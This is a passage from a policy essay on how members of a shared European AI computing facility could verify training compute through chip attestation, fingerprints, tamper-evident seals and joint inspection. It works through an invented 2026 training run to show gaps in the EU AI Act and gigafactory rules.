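Shavit adapted the idea for inspectors. Software on the chip would periodically save fingerprints of the weights and send them to a server that the verifier trusts. Inspectors would later examine the records of a sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the declared run. The developer could not invent a convincing history afterwards, because the server would already have the fingerprints.

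Recomputing checks only what the developer has declared. A developer could prove how it trained one model while secretly training another, so the members would also need the power and network readings. Recomputing also exposes the code, data and weights to whoever does it. Cryptographers have methods for proving a calculation without revealing it, but Shavit found them too inefficient for training runs. He proposed that the two sides do the checking on a neutral cluster they both agree on.

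### What has been built

Of the immature mechanisms, Ansari thinks a treaty would most need on-chip metering, proof of training, guarantee processors and switches built into the chip. These ratings are one researcher's judgement. As of April 2026, no published work described a working version of either leading metering design or a test of one against physical attack, though companies or intelligence agencies may have done more in secret.

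Ansari also includes physical inspection and controls on chip-making equipment in the core of a treaty system, and both are available now. Location checks have progressed from a prototype to a product that Nvidia is developing, which is consistent with their "near-term" rating. Avellar and Grunewald think the checks could be in use within about a year, and rate their effectiveness "High".

Experts disagree widely about the rest. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware that rival states could use to verify each other's claims. The most optimistic is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that the hardware can never work. These estimates are a poor basis for designing a facility that depends on such hardware from its first day.

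Aarne and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, give estimates that are more useful for planning. They expect leading chip firms to need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years for the mechanisms to spread widely enough. Most of the second period is spent waiting for new chips to replace old ones around the world. A shared facility that bought all its machines new could avoid that wait, but its members would still have to persuade a manufacturer to start development. If one had started in mid-2026, the first suitable chips might be ready between early 2028 and mid-2030.

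### Whom the members have to trust

Attestation moves trust from the operator to the manufacturer. A verifier accepts a chip's signature because the manufacturer certifies that the key belongs to a real chip. For a shared facility, the manufacturer's government would almost certainly be the United States. If that government forced the manufacturer to vouch for false keys or approve altered control software, every check that relied on those keys or that software would still appear to succeed.

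China acted on this kind of suspicion in the summer of 2025, when its regulators summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulators cited unnamed American experts who said Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely disabling its chips. They also mentioned the calls in Congress for compulsory tracking. Features that reassure the supplier state can alarm buyers, whether or not the H20 has them.

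Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling chips remotely is political, because whoever holds the switch gains power over every country that uses the chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't turn off a reactor. A shared facility could accept location checks but refuse any switch that a single government controls.

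Joint inspection can reduce the members' dependence on any one party. The UN Scientific Advisory Board wants several states to examine the hardware and software for hidden backdoors. Each member could install its own meter on the same power feed and compare readings with the others. A false reading would then stand out, unless several members had agreed to falsify theirs in the same way.

Petrie and colleagues recommend building guarantee processors, the devices that do the measuring, from published designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that any member's engineers can read the logic. A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so members would have to take finished devices at random, open some of them and compare them with the plans. The sampled devices would be lost, a small loss in an order of many thousands.

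Random selection is also useful for the AI chips, whose designs will stay secret. If the members drew chips by lot from each delivery and tested them in their own laboratories, a supplier planting altered chips could not know which ones to leave unaltered. A backdoor in the common design would be in every sample, but it might be hidden too well for any laboratory to find. Ansari considers tampering in the design or the factory a more serious threat from states than attacks on individual chips, because it affects a whole production run. This is a strong reason to keep the power and network monitors independent of the chip's manufacturer.

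The members could build the test cluster for recomputing from chips chosen in the same way and keep it in a room that no member can enter alone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests applying this principle to entire data centres, which the parties would build and guard together for sensitive work. A shared facility already comes close to this, but it stands in one country, whose police could force their way in.

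### Hiding the work from the operator

Members also want to keep their code, data and weights secret from each other. Confidential computing, which uses the trusted execution environments described above, can do this on a shared machine. A team's files stay encrypted outside the protected part of the processor, and the keys exist only inside it. An administrator who copied the machine's memory would get unreadable data.

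The encryption blocks the facility's own security staff as well as a spy with a stolen administrator's account. If the staff suspected that a vaccine project was designing a toxin, they could no longer open the code to check. They would have only the chip-hours, power readings and network traffic as evidence. A facility that encrypted everything would protect its members' secrets but lose much of its ability to investigate those members.

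The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a way around this problem. The parties agree on a checking program that they can all read. The program runs inside the protected environment on private inputs, such as one party's model and another party's test questions, and releases only the final result. Attestation confirms that the agreed program produced the result.

A shared facility could make such a check a condition of running encrypted jobs. The program might search the training data for agreed categories of dangerous material and return only yes or no. A team could cheat by submitting clean data for the check and training on something else, so the facility would need fingerprints to show that the run used the checked data. The program would miss any danger its developers had not thought of. For the few largest runs, inspectors reading the code in confidence would probably find more than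 the program.

The scientists on the UN board doubt that today's confidential computing can protect secrets against every attack a state could mount. A member that ran its most valuable model on the shared machine would therefore still have to trust the guards and the host government as well as the cryptography.

### A willing owner and an unwilling one

Most research on verification assumes an owner who may be hiding something. A public facility starts from a much better position, because its members can write the checks into the contracts before anyone pours concrete. They could require:

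- attestation records that every member can check, and notice of any change to the chips' control software
- space on the power lines and network cables for the members' own monitors
- a supply of chips, drawn by lot, for testing and for the recomputing cluster
- a ban on remote disabling without the agreement of several members
- a right of entry for inspectors at any hour

The manufacturer may not agree to all of this. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so an order for 100,000 would be about 0.5% of the total. EuroHPC would have more influence negotiating once for all the gigafactories than seven consortia would have negotiating separately. The demands about the building don't need the manufacturer's consent and would be expensive to add later.

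*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight sets of proposals for international agreements and separates watching known chips from finding hidden ones. It predicts that watching known chips will remain manageable even if dangerous models come to need much less compute, because inspectors can watch each chip and can cut the power to the whole site if they are still in doubt. Hidden chips get harder to find as the sites get smaller. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

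Epoch AI had located only 15% of the world's frontier chips, though it was looking just for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Even perfect verification at a shared facility would therefore not reveal what a member does at home. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency then began to consider everything it could learn about a state's nuclear abilities. The members of a shared facility could ask each other to declare their large national clusters too, but a state may well refuse to open a military site in return for computing time.

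### Seals and broken seals

Physical tampering can defeat the safeguards on current chips. Chipmakers designed these safeguards to isolate cloud customers from one another, and mostly did not account for an attacker with physical access and plenty of time. The state hosting a shared facility could be such an attacker.

Ansari argues that verification does not need tamper-proof chips, and sorts attackers by their resources. A company that wants to avoid reporting will mostly try to change the software, which signed control software can largely prevent. A well-funded criminal group might physically attack a few devices, so the protection has to make cheating cost more than complying. A state with specialist laboratories can probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive.

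Against a state, then, the aim would be tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces inspectors can find. The IAEA, for example, keeps surveillance cameras in containers that show whether someone has opened them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing every camera in a data centre within view of another, which would record anyone who interfered with it. They add that a live feed alone is no longer good evidence, because AI can fake one, and mention a nuclear safeguard that combines cameras with laser scanners around the guarded objects.

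Tamper evidence is also more realistic for a facility with resident inspectors than for a data centre that outsiders visit twice a year. Resident inspectors can check a sample of seals every day, which gives a host little time to hide the signs of a break-in.

The members would have to decide beforehand how to treat a broken seal, because devices can also fail without tampering. They could count any chip without valid readings as having worked at full speed on an undeclared run. If 1,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, gave no valid readings for a day, the facility's unexplained total would rise by about 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold for a model with systemic risk. An ordinary fault would therefore cause no crisis, but the other members would soon lose patience with a host that kept losing readings.

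A seal that shows tampering is enough for counting compute, because the members can still stop a run or suspend its owner after they find the damage. It doesn't protect secrets, because if a state broke into a protected processor and copied another member's weights, that member would learn of the theft only after the weights were gone.

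## One training run followed through a shared facility in late 2026

No shared facility of frontier size exists yet, so the following case is invented. Twenty European states have bought equal shares of the computing time at a site with 100,000 US-designed accelerators. The site is in an EU country, and a company runs it under the EU's rules for gigafactories.

Three public research institutes, each in a different member state, want to train a language model together. They ask for 10,000 accelerators for 60 days. One of their researchers is a Chinese citizen. The operator confirms the booking on 1 October 2026, and training starts on 1 November.

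If each chip has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the run achieves 40% of it, the 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and 2.1 × 10²⁵ in 60 days. The run crosses the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ on day 29. The institutes have an innocent reason to combine their national shares, because each share equals only 5,000 chips running continuously. Split equally, the run uses about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from each state's share, which is below the threshold.

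| Step | Who acts, and what they can see | Rule in force | What no rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Three national funding bodies, each with one institute's proposal | Each state's agreement with EuroHPC on its share | Comparing the three proposals |
| Vetting | The operator and the institutes: names, employers and funders | The EU's "robust" screening, and the American rule on customers based in countries such as China | A common standard of proof |
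| Allocation | The operator: the size and dates of the block | Computing time in proportion to what each state paid | Adding the three shares together |
| Monitoring | The operator: chip-hours, power and traffic, but not code or data | General security duties | Telling the other 17 states |
| Reporting | The lead institute: everything about the model | Notification under the AI Act | A report from the operator |
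| Audit | The operator and EuroHPC's board: yearly totals | A yearly report with data on the EU's own share | A joint audit of the national shares |
| Release | The three institutes: the weights | The AI Act's duties for models on the market | Consent from the other members |

### Three applications for one run

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*, the gigafactory law, requires each contributing state to sign an agreement with EuroHPC that sets out the state's computing time, its schedule, and its reporting and audit requirements. EuroHPC is therefore a party to all three agreements behind this run and could add up the shares, but the regulation does not require it to.

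The Chinese researcher would probably pass every check. Eligibility for the EU's own share depends on location, not nationality, and the states set the rules for their own shares. The public governance body reviews some agreements with organisations from outside the EU, but the researcher works for a European institute. The American rule of November 2026 depends on where a customer is headquartered, so it would not apply either.

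The rule would apply if a Chinese company were the real customer. If the chips match the H100, 10,000 of them have a total processing performance of about 158 million, 13 times the level the rule treats as significant. The screening staff should therefore spend their time checking who funds the institutes and who can give them instructions.

The operator is the first party to see the whole run, because it has to reserve 10,000 connected chips for the same 60 days. It could calculate the run's total computation in a minute, but no rule requires it to do so or to tell the 17 states that are not involved.

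### While the chips are running

During the run, the operator sees 14.4 million chip-hours, a load of about 10 megawatts and steady traffic between the chips. The host state sees less. It also has little authority over the model because only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on developers of general-purpose models, so a regulator in the host country could not use those rules to demand the training records.

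If somebody steals the weights of a model with systemic risk, its provider must report the theft to the Commission as a serious incident. The operator would probably notice the theft first, so the contract for the computing time would have to require the operator to warn the institutes at once.

The audit also helps little, because the data in the yearly report to EuroHPC's board have to cover only the EU's computing time, and this run used only national time.

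### Which institute is the provider?

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider", the person or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a consortium has a model developed and releases it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

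The facility is not the provider if it only supplies the chips, but it could become the provider by commissioning the model and releasing it under its own name, as some proposals for a CERN for AI recommend.

The three institutes should name a provider in their application, because the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million, even if that exceeds 3% of its turnover. An institute with a turnover of €100 million could therefore be fined 15% of that. A consortium without legal personality or money of its own would be harder to fine.

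The provider also can't wait until day 29 to give notice. The European Commission expects developers to estimate their training compute before a large run, so the two-week limit for notification starts when they know the result. The lead institute knew by 1 October, so its notice was due by 15 October, before training began. The notice must give the total to two significant figures and explain the method used to estimate it. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The run would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP only if utilisation fell below about 19%.

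Splitting the work between institutes would not avoid the duty. If each institute trained a separate model and they then merged the weights, the European Commission would add up the compute used for all three. It would also count the compute used to generate unpublished training data, including any data the team threw away. It would not count compute used for failed experiments or safety tests.

The Commission's reliance on the institute to come forward is the weak point. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026. The office can hardly send a request to an institute it doesn't know about. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that makes a similar criticism. Its signatories, including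 researchers and members of the European Parliament, want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of compute. A shared facility already has the records needed to verify compute use.

### How far the research exemption reaches

The institutes might answer that they are doing science. The AI Act exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that legislators kept this wording when they amended the Act in July 2026.

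If the institutes used the model only in their own experiments, the exemption would probably cover them. They would then not have to notify anyone, and three institutes could each hold a copy of a model trained with twice the threshold compute. This is a serious gap for non-proliferation, because a thief can use stolen weights equally well whether or not their owner meant to publish them.

The exemption is harder to claim if the institutes plan to publish the weights, because companies will then use the model too. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market, even if the model is free. The institutes can still argue that academic publication falls outside the Act's definition, which covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European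 Union can settle the point.

The Commission has shown some sympathy for academic developers. It dropped several university and non-profit models from its reference examples because it did not consider them typical of the models the Act should cover. But those models took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, at most 1/200 of the compute in this run.

Timing is another difficulty. *Recital 25*, in the explanatory text at the start of the Act, exempts even product-oriented research from the rules until a model reaches the market or goes into service, yet the Commission wants some developers to notify it before training. Lexis+, a legal information service, says this tension creates uncertainty. A team that had not decided whether to release its model could argue on day 29 that it was not yet a provider.

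Later use can also end the exemption. If one of the three governments took a copy of the model and used it to decide benefit claims, the model would probably count as being on the market, because the European Commission includes internal uses that affect people's rights. The lead institute would be safest notifying the Commission whatever its plans are, and the notice needs little more than a number and the method used to calculate it.

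### Publishing the weights

Suppose the institutes decide in January to publish the model. The Act exempts developers of smaller open models from some paperwork, but the European Commission does not extend this exemption to models with systemic risk, so the provider would have the full set of duties.

The institute could show compliance by following the EU's code of practice for these models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission has not yet asked for formal technical standards. If the institute ignores the code, it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

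The Commission may ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market, but this would not delete copies people had already downloaded. The gigafactory law gives the other 17 states no right to object before publication, so the facility's own access rules would have to give them that right.

The outcome could be different if the institutes had won free computing time from the EU's share through the competition for open frontier models. Winners must make their models widely available, so a team that accepted those terms could hardly claim that its model was only for research. The Council of the European Union's regulation makes no exception to this requirement for a model that turns out to be dangerous, so EuroHPC should add one to the competition rules.

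### If the facility had immunity, like CERN

A company operates the site in this case, so the operator has no diplomatic immunity. EU law governs its agreement with EuroHPC, and the host state's law governs anything EU law does not cover. The agreement must let the Court of Justice settle disputes and must give the EU "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" of the site.

The 20 states could instead have founded the facility by treaty. CERN's member states gave it the immunities "necessary for the exercise of its official activities" in a protocol reproduced on the Dutch government's website, Overheid.nl (2007). These immunities protect CERN's independence and prevent any single member state from influencing it directly (Forkel-Wirth, 2016). As a result, according to Roy's *Licensing procedure for LHC* (2007), national laws "are not applicable" to CERN, which writes its own safety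 rules.

Immunity of this kind would probably exempt a computing facility from ordinary reporting to the host state and from inspections it had not agreed to. It would also protect the other members from a host that wanted to read their files. But an organisation can accept inspection by treaty, as CERN did for radiation safety.

CERN (2010) set out the terms in a draft agreement with its host states, France and Switzerland. CERN writes the rules, and the two countries' safety authorities certify that the rules protect people as well as national law would. The three parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities visit the site with their own experts, and CERN must respond to their requests. CERN also sends them a yearly summary of its sealed radioactive sources and reports significant events immediately. Either host may take measures for its own security, including asking CERN to suspend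 operations.

The parties signed the agreement in November 2010. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), an announcement by the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), describes it as a formal framework for monitoring by the host countries that respects CERN's special status. The agreement came into force on 16 September 2011, according to ASN's *Protection against ionising radiation and the safety of CERN's facilities*.

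A computing facility could copy much of this. It would write rules for declaring training runs, and the host authorities would certify them. Its inventory would list chips instead of radioactive sources, and stolen weights would count as a significant event.

Some parts would need changing. CERN and its hosts agree on the dates and subjects of regular visits in advance, although they can arrange extra ones. That works for radioactive equipment, which is difficult to hide, but a team can pause a training run before the inspectors arrive. Disputes go to the president of CERN's Council and then, if necessary, an arbitrator, which could easily take longer than 60 days. Only the host states take part in the inspections. This makes sense for radiation, which mainly threatens the neighbours, but all 20 members of the shared facility would have an interest in a stolen model.

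If the facility crossed a border, its hosts would also have to agree on who could enter which part. France and Switzerland have done this for CERN. A treaty text published by the United Nations refers to each country's right to intervene on the other's part of the site in certain circumstances. CERN lists separate host-state agreements on contractors and emergencies, so one on training runs would fit the pattern.

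The facility's immunity would not extend to the three institutes, which remain subject to national and EU law. The Commission could still question and fine the lead institute, but it might be unable to obtain the operator's logs because organisations of this kind usually have protected archives. The founding treaty should waive that protection for records of large runs.

If the facility trained and released its own model, immunity would be a bigger obstacle. The AI Act's express exemption for international organisations covers only police and judicial cooperation, so the facility might have all of a provider's duties while the Commission had no means of enforcing them.

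### Dividing the duties

One contract for the whole run, signed before the operator releases the chips, could settle most of what the law leaves open. A sensible division would be:

- The operator counts the run as one project, whoever pays for it, and sends the running total to all 20 states.
- The lead institute accepts that it is the provider and lists everyone who can copy the weights.
- Each of the three states vouches for its own institute and reports any change in its funding or instructions.
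- The host state guarantees entry to inspectors and receives the same reports as every other member.
- The supplier state receives counts of the chips, but no records of what they computed.

The institutes may object to 17 other governments watching their project, but the totals, which the operator already has, would not reveal code or data. EuroHPC has not yet signed any gigafactory agreements, so it could still require such a contract for large runs.

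### The purpose changes midway

On day 30, the defence ministry in the lead institute's country asks the team to continue training on data about attacking computer networks. The chip-hours, power and traffic stay the same, so the operator notices nothing.

The public governance body has a say in the site's overall purpose, but not in the purpose of a single project. The AI Act's defence exemption could also remove the Commission's authority just when the other members most want an investigation.

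The contract would not help much either, because the state that should report the new instructions is the one that gave them. The other two institutes are a better safeguard if they can see the training data. To avoid their scrutiny, the lead institute would have to copy the weights and continue alone. A limit on downloads and a rule against starting new jobs from the saved weights could prevent this. Fingerprints of the training data would also let inspectors check later whether the team had used the data it declared.

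A change from scientific to commercial use is easier to handle. The research exemption would end, and the institute would have two weeks to notify the Commission. Compute used in the first 30 days would count towards the total.

### A member state is suspended

Suppose the purpose stays the same, but on day 30 the other members suspend the lead institute's state. By then, each of the three states has used 100,000 of its 200,000 chip-days. The two remaining states can keep about 6,700 chips running until day 60, which would bring the total to 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 2.1 × 10²⁵.

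The suspended state has paid for time it can no longer use and could reasonably demand its money back. The gigafactory article in the Council of the European Union's regulation contains no procedure for suspending a state's computing time. The members should agree on a refund in advance, because fear of a lawsuit may otherwise delay a suspension.

The weights are more urgent. By day 30, training has used just over 10²⁵ FLOP, and the suspended institute may have a copy of the weights. If it doesn't, announcing a vote in the morning would give it time to download one by midday. The operator should therefore freeze downloads before the members debate the suspension. A computing facility may have only hours to act, whereas CERN let the last Russian institutes stay for more than two years after the invasion of Ukraine.

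The model may also need a new provider. The European Commission treats an organisation that modifies another's model as the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. (The fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk applies only when the organisation cannot find out or estimate the original figure.) The two remaining institutes would add about two-thirds of the compute used so far, so they would probably become providers and have to send their own notification.

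### The supplier state objects

In the last variation, no member is suspended, but on day 30 the US government objects to the Chinese researcher. It cannot stop the run quickly because the chips are already installed. At the replacement rate of the American centre mentioned earlier, about seven of the 10,000 chips would fail in 60 days, and the operator could replace them with others from the site.

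Even if American officials discovered that a Chinese company was behind the project, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The American rule took effect on day 19 of the run, and it allows extra time for sites that already had such customers. The run would finish before the deadline, on 30 December.

The threat to the next delivery of chips is more serious, because it affects all 20 members, including 17 that have no part in this project. The operator has a strong commercial reason to give way, and it could close the researcher's account overnight. The gigafactory law does not require the operator to get the public governance body's consent before removing a user at another government's request.

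The American officials might be right about the researcher, so the operator needs a way to act at once. It could block the researcher's access to the weights under the same arrangement as for a disputed application, with a time limit and a panel of security-cleared officials. If the United States refused to show the panel any evidence, the operator would restore access, and the members would have to accept the risk to their next delivery.
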